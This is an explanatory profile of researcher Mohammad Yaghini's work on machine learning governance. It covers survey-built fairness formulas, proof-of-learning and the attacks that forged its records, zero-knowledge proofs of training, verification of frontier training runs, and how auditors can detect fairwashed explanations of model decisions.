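# Mohammad Yaghini on proof-of-learning, fairness auditing and regulation games

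## Who is Mohammad Yaghini, and what does governing machine learning mean in his work?

Mohammad Yaghini is a machine learning researcher who studies how outsiders can check what a company says about its models, and how a regulator can hold the company to a standard. Machine learning models learn patterns from data to make predictions, which organisations use to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. Outsiders rarely see the data or the training, so if a bank says that its lending model treats two groups alike, or that the model reveals nothing about any individual customer, nobody else may be able to confirm it. Yaghini and his co-authors use the term "machine learning governance" for the effort to make such claims checkable.

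He earned his first degree at Isfahan University of Technology in Iran, in a group working on game theory and mechanism design, the study of how to set rules for parties who pursue their own interests. Carmela Troncoso then supervised his master's in data science at EPFL in Lausanne. He joined Nicolas Papernot's CleverHans Lab at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute for his doctorate. He was a graduate fellow of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society in 2021–22 and became a Meta PhD fellow in 2022, according to Meta's profile *Mohammad Yaghini* and the Vector Institute's speaker page *Mohammad Yaghini*.

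It is unclear whether he has finished his doctorate. His DBLP bibliography, *Mohammad Yaghini*, updated in December 2025, contains no thesis, while an undated profile on The Org, *Mohammad Yaghini*, describes him as a doctoral student but also lists a Toronto PhD. His latest published affiliation is still Toronto and Vector, in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (Yaghini, Menart and colleagues, 2025). His few statements in his own voice are short biographies. His views come mainly from papers, and every paper on the DBLP list has co-authors, so the positions below belong to groups. Most of the papers since 2018 concern model ownership, fairness or privacy.

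### Builders, regulators and a first fairness rule

The builder is the company or person that trains a model and wants it to be as accurate as possible. The regulator sets a requirement, measures whether the model meets it and can impose a penalty. An auditor is anyone outside the builder who tests a model or a claim about it, so a regulator that does its own measuring is also an auditor.

A regulator needs requirements it can measure. The fairness requirement that recurs in Yaghini's work is demographic parity, which means that a model must give each outcome to every group at nearly the same rate. The largest permitted gap is γ. Suppose a lender's model approves 120 of 200 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B. The approval rates are 60% and 45%, so the gap is 15 percentage points, and the model fails if γ is 10 points. The lender could comply by approving five more people from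 group B, which raises that group's rate to 50%, or by rejecting ten more from group A, which lowers that group's rate to 55% and helps nobody. Demographic parity doesn't take into account which applicants would have repaid the loan.

Yaghini, Menart and colleagues compare each group's rate with the rate among everyone outside the group. With more than two groups, a model can therefore pass even if two groups differ by more than γ. For example, if three groups of equal size have approval rates of 56%, 50% and 44%, no group differs from the rest by more than 9 points. The model passes at γ = 10, although the top and bottom groups are 12 points apart.

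### Letting people set the formula

Demographic parity is one of many fairness formulas, and several of the best-known cannot hold at the same time, so someone has to choose among them. Yaghini worked on this problem during his master's dissertation, as a visiting student at ETH Zürich. The resulting paper, *A Human-in-the-loop Framework* (Yaghini, Krause and Heidari, 2019), uses people's judgments to build a fairness formula for a particular setting.

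They argue against using an off-the-shelf formula with the example of equality of odds, which requires a model to make false positive and false negative errors at the same rates in every group. In the example, a model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and a high-risk prediction means jail. Anyone who applies equality of odds here accepts that future reoffending is a good measure of what a defendant deserves, and that the prediction is a good measure of how much the decision helps or harms them. Many people might also want to consider the defendant's age or dependent children, but engineers who choose the formula settle these moral questions without asking anyone.

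That shows that each formula carries moral assumptions, but not that a fixed formula must be wrong. The paper's method also ends in a fixed formula for each setting, though different people supply the assumptions.

To make the assumptions adjustable, the authors borrow equality of opportunity from economics. The model has three ingredients. Circumstance, *c*, covers attributes that should not affect how well a person fares. Desert, *d*, sums up whatever can justify a difference. Utility, *u*, is the benefit or harm that the decision brings. A decision policy φ is fair if people with the same desert face the same distribution of utility whatever their circumstances:

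$$F^{\phi}(u \mid c, d) = F^{\phi}(u \mid c', d) \quad \text{for all } c, c' \text{ and } d,$$

where *F* is the share of people whose utility is *u* or less. Familiar formulas drop out as special cases. Let desert be the true outcome, circumstance be group membership and utility be the prediction, and the condition becomes equality of odds. Treat everyone as equally deserving instead, and it becomes demographic parity with no gap allowed.

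The questionnaire determines the three ingredients. Its first part has five questions, each about whether it is ethically acceptable for a particular attribute to affect the decision. Attributes that a respondent rejects become circumstance. In the second part, the respondent sees 25 pairs of hypothetical defendants and picks the defendant from each pair who deserves more leniency. In the third part, the respondent sees 25 more pairs, this time with the algorithm's predictions, and picks the defendant who benefits more from the decision. The possible answers are "clearly" or "possibly" one defendant or the other, with no neutral option.

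Desert is then a weighted sum of a defendant's attributes, with the weights δ to be found. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ list the attributes of the two defendants, the model gives the probability of choosing the first as

$$\Phi\big(\delta \cdot (s_1 - s_2)\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Two defendants with equal scores each have a 50% chance. If they differ only in that the first faces a felony charge, and the weight on a felony is −0.46, a respondent picks the first about 32% of the time. The authors choose the weights that make a respondent's answers most likely, with a "clearly" counting double, and they cap the overall length of the weight vector, so the relative sizes matter more than the absolute ones. They estimate utility in the same way and then average the weights across respondents. A majority vote decides which attributes count as circumstance.

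### The criminal risk experiment

The authors tried this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They drew the defendants from records of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The two defendants in a pair differed in at most two attributes, which made the comparison easier for respondents and let the weights emerge from fewer questions; simulations had suggested that 25 would be enough. The paper reports 90 participants, though one caption has 99. These are the average weights from Yaghini, Krause and Heidari:

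| Attribute of the defendant | Weight in desert | Weight in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Not Caucasian | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Male | −0.19 | −0.07 |
| Under 25 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Felony charge | −0.46 | −0.09 |
| Number of prior convictions | −0.25 | −0.08 |
| Will reoffend within two years | −0.41 | −0.18 |
| Predicted to reoffend | not shown | −0.43 |

One sentence in the paper gives the desert weight for felony charge to prior convictions and vice versa, but the paper's breakdowns by type of respondent agree with the order here. The two weights are also hard to compare directly, because a charge is either a felony or not, while prior convictions are a count. If the count was not scaled before it entered the sum, two extra convictions would outweigh a felony charge.

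Respondents thought that more than the true outcome and the prediction mattered, which supports the paper's criticism of equality of odds. More oddly, most of them called race and gender morally irrelevant in the first part, race especially, but gave weight to both in the second. They may have been inconsistent, or they may have believed that race should never count against a defendant but that leniency can make up for biased courts. Some of their written comments suggest the second explanation, but averages cannot distinguish between the two. This matters for the formula because race ends up both as a circumstance that should make no difference and as a factor in what a defendant deserves.

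The averages also depend on who answered. Liberals, who made up 65% of the sample, gave race a desert weight of 0.16, while conservatives gave it 0.01. Respondents under 40 favoured young defendants (0.18), while older respondents slightly disfavoured them (−0.03). Switching from simple averaging to a statistical model designed to find common ground gave prior convictions much more weight. The authors rightly treat the subgroup figures as illustrations because the sample was so small.

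Finally, they compared classifiers trained under different fairness methods and found that their own notion was best at evening out utility between groups. This is weak evidence in its favour, because they measured utility with the function they had just estimated, and the other methods were designed for different targets.

### From what people judge fair to what is fair

People can be wrong about fairness, so even a perfect measurement of these respondents' beliefs would not establish what is fair. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) came close to denying this in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, where they argued that the most appropriate formula is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness in the given context. In their Mechanical Turk experiments, demographic parity matched participants' choices best.

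That finding fits poorly with the later one, because demographic parity doesn't account for charges or prior convictions, and respondents in the COMPAS scenario gave both considerable weight. The two findings don't flatly contradict each other, since the scenarios and designs differed. The format probably matters too. The closest match on a short list of formulas can still be a poor match, and people who compare individuals may notice things that a comparison of group rates hides. If so, what people judge fair depends partly on how researchers ask them.

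Yaghini, Krause and Heidari do not endorse crowdsourcing as a way to settle moral dilemmas. They reject the idea that a simple majority may decide the rights of a minority, and they want a way to overrule opinions that violate basic rights or rest on stereotypes. Overruling an opinion as prejudiced requires a standard of fairness that did not come from the survey, though they do not spell this out. The survey can therefore inform a fairness rule, but agreeing with the survey does not make the rule fair.

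A better defence of the method is that somebody will set the weights, and a published survey at least lets others see and dispute them. But that defence works only if the survey reached the right people. Of its respondents, 9% were African-American and 4% Hispanic, compared with 13% and 18% in the cited census figures. The study also did not seek out defendants, victims or judges. Several respondents objected that no court can know whether a defendant will reoffend, yet that factor has the second-largest desert weight in the table.

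### Governance as dealings between parties

Even if people agreed on a formula, someone would still have to enforce it. *SoK: Machine Learning Governance* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021) surveys that wider problem. "SoK" stands for systematization of knowledge, a type of survey common in computer security. Yaghini was one of five student authors with equal credit. The paper defines governance as standardising how the parties to a machine learning system deal with each other, so that its use benefits society.

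They define more roles than builder, regulator and auditor. A model owner has a task and decides who may use the model. The model builder trains a model for the task on data from a data collector. End users receive the predictions, and adversaries try to disrupt any stage. A trusted arbitrator, also called the regulator, audits the others and resolves disputes. One company may fill several roles, and for simplicity they treat the body that writes a standard and the body that enforces it as one.

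The survey starts with ownership, because nobody can hold a company responsible for a model that the company can disown. Owners also need to show that a rival's model is a stolen copy. They can plant a watermark, a secret query with a distinctive response, but it may not survive if a thief rebuilds the model from its answers. Dataset inference, which Yaghini developed with Pratyush Maini and Papernot, tests whether a suspect model learned from the owner's data, but it cannot prove ownership when that data is public. A third approach, proof-of-learning, relies on a record of the training run.

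Once a model has an owner, accountability means tracing known failures to whoever caused them and auditing for unknown ones. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call an audit internal when the owner and auditor are the same entity and external when they are independent. But they also describe internal audits as ones in which regulators see the model's code and logs, which confuses who does the audit with how much the auditor can see. An independent auditor with full access fits neither label well, and their best example depends on access. If a person asks a company to remove their data from a model, an auditor who can read the code can check that retraining left the data out, while one who can only query the model has to guess from its answers, with many false alarms. Relying on queries also leaves room for fairwashing, in which a simpler explanation model makes an unfair model look fair.

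Assurance is evidence, ideally gathered before any failure, that a model meets its requirements. Yaghini and his co-authors want more of it to come from the training algorithm and less from inspecting the finished model. This approach is more developed for privacy than for fairness. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one person's data can change the result of training, and private training methods track how much of the privacy budget ε has been used (a smaller ε means stronger privacy). Most techniques for reducing unfairness have no formal guarantee.

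The last step is managing the model's life cycle, which means removing what it learned from withdrawn data, teaching it new behaviour, and retiring it. Retraining from scratch gives the strongest assurance that the model retains nothing from someone's data, but it takes the most computation. The paper leaves it to regulators to decide when a less demanding method is enough.

Because all these parties want different things, Yaghini and his co-authors propose treating governance as a mathematical game, a situation where each party's best choice depends on what the others do. In their worked scenario, the regulator requires ε below 10 and a demographic parity gap below 10%. The owner picks its own targets and commissions two builders, who compete without seeing each other's choices. The owner accepts one model, the regulator measures it, and fines or tax breaks follow in proportion to how far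 the model misses or beats the limits. The game then repeats, and the regulator can revise its rules. The privacy limit is presumably a placeholder, since ε = 10 allows one person's record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 22,000 in the worst case.

The paper presents the scenario without a solution. It leaves out most of the payoffs and notes that exact equilibria, where no party gains by changing its choice alone, are hard to compute in games of this kind. It calls on other researchers to formalise games with several parties, separate objectives and imperfect information. It also assumes a trustworthy regulator, but acknowledges that this may not hold under an authoritarian government and warns that the law may keep even a trusted regulator from seeing sensitive information. Yaghini's later regulation games specify the payoffs for fewer parties, with one builder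 facing regulators for fairness and privacy.

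## Can a developer prove that it trained a model?

A large neural network is expensive to train but cheap to copy, and nothing in the finished model shows who trained it. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), joint lead authors Hengrui Jia and Yaghini and their colleagues proposed that developers keep a record of the training run so that someone else can recompute part of it. They had two uses in mind. If someone steals a model and two companies both claim it (the problem that opens the group's later governance survey), a court could ask each company for its record. A company that pays others to do part of its training could also use the record to check that they did the work correctly. In both cases, a prover claims to have done the training and a verifier checks the claim.

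### The record and the check

The method relies on stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which usually start out as random numbers. At each step, the computer takes a small batch of examples, measures the network's error on them, and calculates the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. It then moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

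$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, \nabla \hat{L}_t(W_t),$$

where $W_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $\hat{L}_t$ for the average error on the batch, and η for the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move. One pass through the data is an epoch, and a training run usually takes many.

The prover keeps a record with four parts: checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals; a list of which examples were in each batch; a short cryptographic fingerprint of those examples; and the settings, such as the learning rate. The fingerprints stop the prover from inventing different data later, so the data can stay private until a dispute arises.

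The prover then encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp. A thief cannot copy the record, and the timestamp shows who published first.

The verifier first tests whether the starting weights are plausibly random. Without this test, a thief could present a stolen model as a lucky random start, train it for a few more steps and hand over a genuine record of those steps. The verifier applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether a set of numbers plausibly came from a stated distribution, to each layer of the network. The test is sensitive enough that, in the experiments, networks failed it after an average of seven training steps on one task and one step on another, when they were barely better than guessing. A prover who started from an existing model has to supply that model's record too. An honest prover is more likely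 to fail when the chain of records is long, because the chances of passing multiply. If each of ten records has a 99% chance of passing, the whole chain passes only about 90% of the time.

The verifier next measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints, picks the Q largest moves in each epoch, and recomputes them from the recorded data and settings. If checkpoints are *k* steps apart, a move passes when

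$$d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \le \delta,$$

where $W'_{t+k}$ is the verifier's result, $W_{t+k}$ is the recorded one and *d* is a measure of distance. The tolerance δ is necessary because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware, and sometimes on the same hardware. It has to be larger than those differences but well below the distance between two models that were trained independently.

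Honest updates tend to be small, while a false record that joins unrelated pieces of training has a large jump where they meet. In one experiment, checking only the largest update in each epoch revealed such a jump. The same number of random checks would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

Even a sound training record covers only the exact model and any models that openly build on it. A thief who trains an imitation on the original's answers can produce a genuine record of that training. Dataset inference can still help settle ownership in such cases, because it looks for traces of the owner's data in the suspect model. It needs no training record, but it gives statistical evidence about the data rather than a check on the computation.

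### What the check costs

The main experiments trained image classifiers for E = 200 epochs of S = 390 steps, or 78,000 steps in total. A prover who saves every *k* steps stores ES/*k* checkpoints, and the verifier recomputes EQ*k* steps. Suppose Q = 1. Saving every 10 steps means storing 7,800 checkpoints, and the verifier recomputes 2,000 steps, or 2.6% of the run. Saving once per epoch means storing only 200 checkpoints, which many developers would keep anyway. But each epoch then has only one recorded update, spanning all 390 steps, so the verifier repeats the whole run.

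One of the networks, ResNet-20, has only about 270,000 weights. At four bytes per weight, 7,800 checkpoints take up about 8.4 gigabytes. For a model with a billion weights, the same number of checkpoints would take up about 31 terabytes, or half that at two bytes per weight.

Privacy suffers more than the 2.6% suggests. Jia and colleagues estimate the share of the training data that the verifier needs to see as

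$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{Qk}{S}\right)^{E}.$$

With a checkpoint every 10 steps, the verifier checks a different small part of each epoch. Over 200 epochs, it checks 99.4% of the training examples at least once.

### Why forgery looked expensive

The security argument relies on hardware noise. Jia and colleagues proved that if each step adds independent noise of the same kind, the entropy (unpredictability) of the whole training path grows in proportion to the number of steps, because each step adds the same amount. The number of plausible paths therefore grows exponentially, so a thief has practically no chance of reproducing the original path by retraining.

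The experiments show that different training paths don't end at nearly the same weights. The theorem leaves that possible in principle, because it is only about the paths. Distances are scaled so that 1 is the gap between two independently trained models. Repeating a whole run on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with the same starting weights and batches gave a model 0.955 away from the original in ℓ2 (straight-line) distance. When single steps were repeated, the largest error was about 0.001. An honest verifier therefore has to check the run in short pieces. Software settings that reduce randomness brought the error for a whole run down to 0.569, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

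A thief who has the final weights might instead work backwards to a plausible starting point. A second theorem shows that the backward process has at least as much entropy as the forward one, so the thief is very unlikely to recover the original path. The theorem does not rule out finding some other path with little computation. The authors conjecture, but do not prove, that reversing a training run with numerical root-finding methods always takes at least as much computation as training. They reason that each backward step needs at least one gradient calculation, as a forward step does. In tests on a small network, going backwards took at least ten times as many calculations as training.

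Even if the conjecture is true, it covers only one way to cheat, which is to reverse the training. A forger succeeds with any record that passes the check.

### False records that passed

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, reported false records that passed the check and took less computation to produce than training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that those forgeries worked only under some settings, but produced others that passed more widely and took a fraction of the computation. Yaghini and the six colleagues who had proposed proof-of-learning with him in 2021 were correcting their own work in this second paper, which they wrote with Congyu Fang.

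*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) showed that a model's owner can produce a valid-looking record that omits an example the model was trained on. The method worked for at least 87.8% of the examples in CIFAR-10 and 98.8% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. This may be the more worrying result for a regulator, because the 2021 definition of security requires only that forging a record take at least as much work as training, and a developer who wants to hide where its data came from has already done that work.

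Timestamps still help in an ownership dispute, because a thief's forgery will have a later date than a record the owner published when training the model. A company checking training it paid someone else to do usually has no earlier record to compare with the one it receives.

Fang and colleagues also explain why nobody can yet prove that this kind of check is secure. Its security depends on assumptions about reproducing training steps, choosing which steps to check, and the difficulty of forgery, and each assumption involves an open problem.

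They proved that for any chosen share of honest results, say 99%, each step has a smallest tolerance δ that accepts that share. But the proof gives no way to calculate δ, because the noise depends on the weights, the software and the hardware. The 2021 protocol used one δ for the whole run, so false steps can pass wherever it is looser than necessary. If the noise is large enough, there may be no δ that accepts nearly all honest steps and rejects nearly all false ones. A tolerance that scales with the size of each update stopped every attack they knew of, but they could not prove that it would stop others.

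A verifier can safely check only some of the steps if an invalid step anywhere guarantees an invalid step among those checked. Checking the largest updates doesn't guarantee this, because the verifier assesses each update on its own and a forger who knows the selection rule can influence which steps are picked. A better rule would have to identify the updates on which the final model depended, and optimisation researchers don't know how to do that.

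The hardest question is whether having the final weights reduces the computation needed to construct a fully valid history. Some simple models have a single best set of weights that everyone who trains to completion will reach, but deep networks have many good solutions. When Fang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 repeatedly with different random starts and batches, the final weights were about 71 units apart, compared with an overall length of about 55 for each set of weights. A forger whose history must end at one particular solution therefore has to use the stolen weights, and no one has proved that this must take a lot of computation. Fang and colleagues tried to forge a fully valid history this way and failed. The forgeries that worked exploited the tolerance and the choice of steps.

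They conclude that a formal proof of robustness is "not currently possible". This is a limit of deep learning theory and doesn't show that every such scheme must fail. According to *PoLO* (2025), a paper on proving ownership with chained watermarks, later ownership schemes that log and replay training inherit the original protocol's weaknesses in privacy, overhead and forgery.

### Removing the noise, or checking during training

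If two computers could get exactly the same result, the verifier would need no tolerance. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a scheme that produced identical results on three types of Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. Different GPUs can add the same numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the totals differ slightly. In the scheme, the trainer and the auditor both calculate at higher precision than the model needs and then round, which removes most of the differences. When a value is so close to a rounding boundary that two GPUs might round it differently, the trainer records which way it rounded and the auditor rounds the same way.

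Because the weights now match exactly, the two sides can compare short fingerprints of the checkpoints. If the final fingerprints differ, a binary search finds where the runs first diverged, and a judge has to recompute only that part. The scheme worked for ResNet-50, with 23 million weights, and the language model GPT-2, with 117 million. Proof-of-learning with a comparison at every step would have needed more than 140 times the storage. However, the auditor has to repeat the entire training run.

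Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid that by checking the run while it happens. Their software takes a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every step, links the fingerprints into a signed chain, and replays about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. An outsider can then check the resulting certificate without repeating the training. Liu and Sharma tested language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, split across two GPUs, the software made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory.

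The random checks work best against cheating that affects many steps. If each step has a 1% chance of being replayed, a single false step escapes 99% of the time, but the chance that 459 false steps all escape is about 1%. In Liu and Sharma's tests, which spread the data tampering evenly over the run, the system caught nearly every attack large enough to poison a model. However, the program that signs the certificate runs on the trainer's own machines. Liu and Sharma scrambled its code and assume that the trainer cannot forge its behaviour or extract its secrets. They describe a cryptographic replacement that avoids this assumption, but the overheads above are for the scrambled program.

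### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer can use one to show that it ran a stated algorithm on a fixed dataset and obtained a particular model, while keeping both the data and the weights secret. This guarantee is much stronger than that of proof-of-learning, and it has no error tolerance that a cheater could exploit. However, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the training method, often a trade secret, becomes public through the proof or the procedure for verifying it.

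The obstacle is cost. *zkDL* (2023) presented the first such proof for deep learning, at less than a second per update for a network with 10 million weights, and Liu and Sharma still consider that too slow. Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), needs far longer for a different network of about the same size, but keeps the final proof small and quick to verify. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, collected figures for several systems. Among them are ZKAudit, which proves training steps for later audits, and Confidential-DPproof, which Papernot co-authored and which proves that training met a differential privacy guarantee. These are the figures, with Liang and colleagues' own system last:

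| What the proof covers | Weights | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 1,000 | 600 s | 30 s |
| Private training of a logistic regression (Confidential-DPproof) | 41,000 | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| One training step of an image model (ZKAudit) | 3.5 million | 328 s | 0.006 s |
| One training step of an image model (Kaizen) | 10.1 million | 882 s | 0.13 s |
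| The score of a finished language model (zkLLMPoT) | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s | under 0.5 s |

Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove one training step, which covers 16 images. At that rate, proving one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take about 32 days, and proving the 200 passes in the proof-of-learning experiments would take more than 17 years.

The last row looks far better because zkLLMPoT proves how well a model performs, not how it was trained. The developer first commits to the weights by publishing a cryptographic value that fixes them without revealing them. The auditor then chooses test sequences, and the developer proves how well the fixed model scores on them. The computation needed doesn't depend on how long training took, and the developer cannot tailor the model to a test it hasn't seen. At 13 billion weights, the proving time is 131 seconds, though Liang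 and colleagues calculated these times by adding up measurements of the main operations, not by timing a complete proof. A more important limitation is that the proof doesn't cover training, so a thief with the stolen weights could produce the same certificate. The certificate can therefore support a claim about what a model does, but it cannot establish who trained the model or on what data.

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) also avoids proving every training step, by basing the proof on how close the model is to the optimum. That closeness is easiest to interpret when there is only one optimum, but deep networks have more than one.

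*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) recommends starting with fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, when developing proofs that cover each training step. Some fine-tuning methods change only a small add-on and leave the large base model fixed, so there is less to prove. The proofs for individual steps can then be combined into one certificate for the run.

### Verifying the largest training runs

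Governments also have reason to want such proofs, because rules for the most advanced AI models increasingly apply above a threshold of total training computation. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang observed in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that enforcement of these rules relies on developers' own reports, because no technical means of verifying training exists. They argue that zero-knowledge proofs could provide one.

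Others expect to need less cryptography. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify many international AI agreements without speculative technology, and some with existing hardware. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design close to the 2021 idea, in which records are committed to in advance and a random sample of them is re-executed in an isolated facility. Zero-knowledge proofs are the fallback, if they mature. The main change is that the evidence comes from taps on the data centre's network, so the verifier depends less on a log that the developer wrote.

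That change matters because a developer can leave a training run out of its own records. Proof-of-learning was designed to show that a run took place, but enforcing a treaty that limits training also requires evidence that no other run did. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes to provide this evidence by verifying that a data centre's work is split into separate compartments. Ordinary use of finished models is naturally split this way, but according to the paper, frontier training cannot be. An inspector could therefore rule out frontier training without seeing the developer's confidential information.

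## Can a fairness claim be checked, and what does fairness cost in privacy and accuracy?

Suppose a bank uses a complex model to decide on loans. It approves 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B. Some rejected customers take their data and decisions to an auditor, who demands an explanation. The bank keeps its model secret but hands over a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, and says the tree follows the same logic as the model.

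The tree agrees with the model on 90 of the 100 applicants in each group, so its fidelity is 90%. But it rejects ten applicants in group A whom the model approved, and approves ten in group B whom the model rejected. The tree therefore approves 50 people from each group, which makes the bank look fair even though its actual decisions haven't changed.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this practice in *Fairwashing* and showed that software can find such explanations. They used Adult Income, a census dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. Their original model had a 13-point gap between men and women. They searched among short lists of if-then rules and found a list that agreed with the model in 90.8% of cases but had a gap of 5.8 points.

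An explanation can have high fidelity to a model and still understate the model's unfairness. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) produced explanations that showed less than half the model's unfairness, with fidelity above 90% on three datasets and above 81% on a fourth. The explanations also worked for people outside the group that had complained, and for models they were not built to explain.

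### What an explanation conceals

In 2022, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, worked out how much unfairness an explanation hides. Let Δ_B be the gap between the groups' approval rates under the original model, and Δ_I the gap under the explanation. Let *T* be the share of the model's approvals that the explanation also approves, and *F* the share of the model's rejections that it approves by mistake. If *T* and *F* are the same in both groups, the hidden part of the gap is

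$$\Delta_B - \Delta_I = \Delta_B\,(1 + F - T).$$

With *T* at 90% and *F* at 10%, an honest explanation of the bank's 20-point gap shows only 16 points, because errors that affect both groups equally bring their approval rates closer together. The explanation will understate the gap unless the model is fair or the explanation copies the model perfectly.

When *T* and *F* differ between groups, extra terms enter the formula. These can raise the apparent gap as well as lower it, so an imperfect explanation can still show the full 20-point gap. Shamsabadi and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing while the original model is unfair. Auditors can still learn from their work that an understated gap doesn't prove deceit.

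Deliberate manipulation leaves another trace, because the explanation has to make different errors in different groups. Shamsabadi and colleagues built a detector, FRAUD-Detect, that looks for this. For each group it lists four rates, $C = (T,\, F,\, 1-F,\, 1-T)$, and then calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two lists:

$$D = \sum_{j=1}^{4} C_{0,j} \ln \frac{C_{0,j}}{C_{1,j}}.$$

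The divergence is zero if the explanation errs at the same rates in both groups, and it grows as the rates move apart. The auditor flags the explanation if *D* exceeds a chosen threshold. For the bank's tree, *D* is infinite because the tree never rejects anyone in group B whom the model approved, so the formula divides by an error rate of zero.

The auditor needs the complainants' data, including their group, the decisions they received, and the explanation's outputs for the same people, but doesn't need access to the original model. With this data, the auditor can also calculate the gap between groups in the complainants' real decisions without using the explanation. FRAUD-Detect is therefore most useful as evidence that the company tampered with its explanation, and isn't needed to show that the decisions were unequal.

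### How well the detector works

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested four types of complex model and two types of explanation on Adult Income, COMPAS and Bank Marketing, a record of a Portuguese bank's sales calls. For one type of model on COMPAS, halving the gap shown by the decision trees that explained it quadrupled the divergence. Divergence was a much weaker signal of manipulation on Bank Marketing. For one pairing of model and explanation, it averaged 0.035 under light manipulation and 0.034 under heavy manipulation. The original models had gaps of only 7 to 10 points on that dataset, so there was little unfairness to hide.

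They also tested a company that knows about the detector and searches for the fairest-looking explanation that will pass. One COMPAS model had a true gap of 21.4 points. With the threshold at 0.2, the company could present a faithful explanation that showed no gap, but at 0.1 the smallest gap it could show was 10.7 points.

The stricter threshold of 0.1 would probably also flag many companies that had done almost nothing wrong, because even light manipulation gave an average divergence of about 0.10 for the same type of model and explanation. The paper's claim that the detector is robust depends on a threshold that may be too strict to use.

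### Why auditors need a second source

One advantage of FRAUD-Detect is that it uses decisions the company made about customers before any audit began. In many audits, the auditor instead queries an interface that the company set up for the audit, and the company can give the auditor different answers from those it gives customers. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues proved in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor who sees only this interface cannot detect manipulated answers that meet the fairness threshold. Sending more queries only measures the false answers more precisely.

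The proposed remedy is to compare the interface with a source the company can't tailor to the auditor, such as its public website. The two rarely match perfectly. For example, a recruitment company's audit interface might record gender, while its website shows only names. The auditor can guess gender from first names and then test whether there are more mismatches than wrong guesses would explain.

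In a simulation on Adult Income, the guesses were right 94.2% of the time. The simulated company had to change 32% of women's negative results to pass the fairness test. Using 127 of 750 queries for cross-checks gave the auditor a 70% chance of catching the company, but left those queries unavailable for measuring the gap. The auditor also has to establish the guesses' accuracy independently, because a company that supplied the figure could pass off its manipulation as guessing errors.

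An auditor can also use a private dataset as the second source. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) showed that an auditor can compare a company's answers with the auditor's own labelled examples, but that this fails if the company knows what the auditor expects. They count FRAUD-Detect among the vulnerable methods because its reference is the company's own decisions.

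According to *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026), a company can hide one percentage point of unfairness in an audit of 400 people, split equally between two groups, by changing only two answers. The paper also cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements and deleted the advertisements those searches would find.

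In their protocol, the company must label a much larger set of cases, and a cryptographic method lets the auditor retrieve some of the labels without revealing which. A dishonest company then has to falsify many more labels, so the auditor is more likely to catch a false one when it compares a few with labels it already knows. In their experiments, the chance of detection often roughly doubled, but it stayed very small on a dataset where the smaller group made up only 8% of cases.

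Access to the inside of the model also helps auditors detect manipulated answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final predictions did no better than chance at spotting this, however many queries they made. Seeing the model's raw scores and internal layers improved detection. More queries and more computing power helped much more than access did in estimating the fairness gap. A regulator can therefore use queries alone to measure how fair the answers are, but not to check whether they are genuine. The classifiers had only five inputs each, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial systems.

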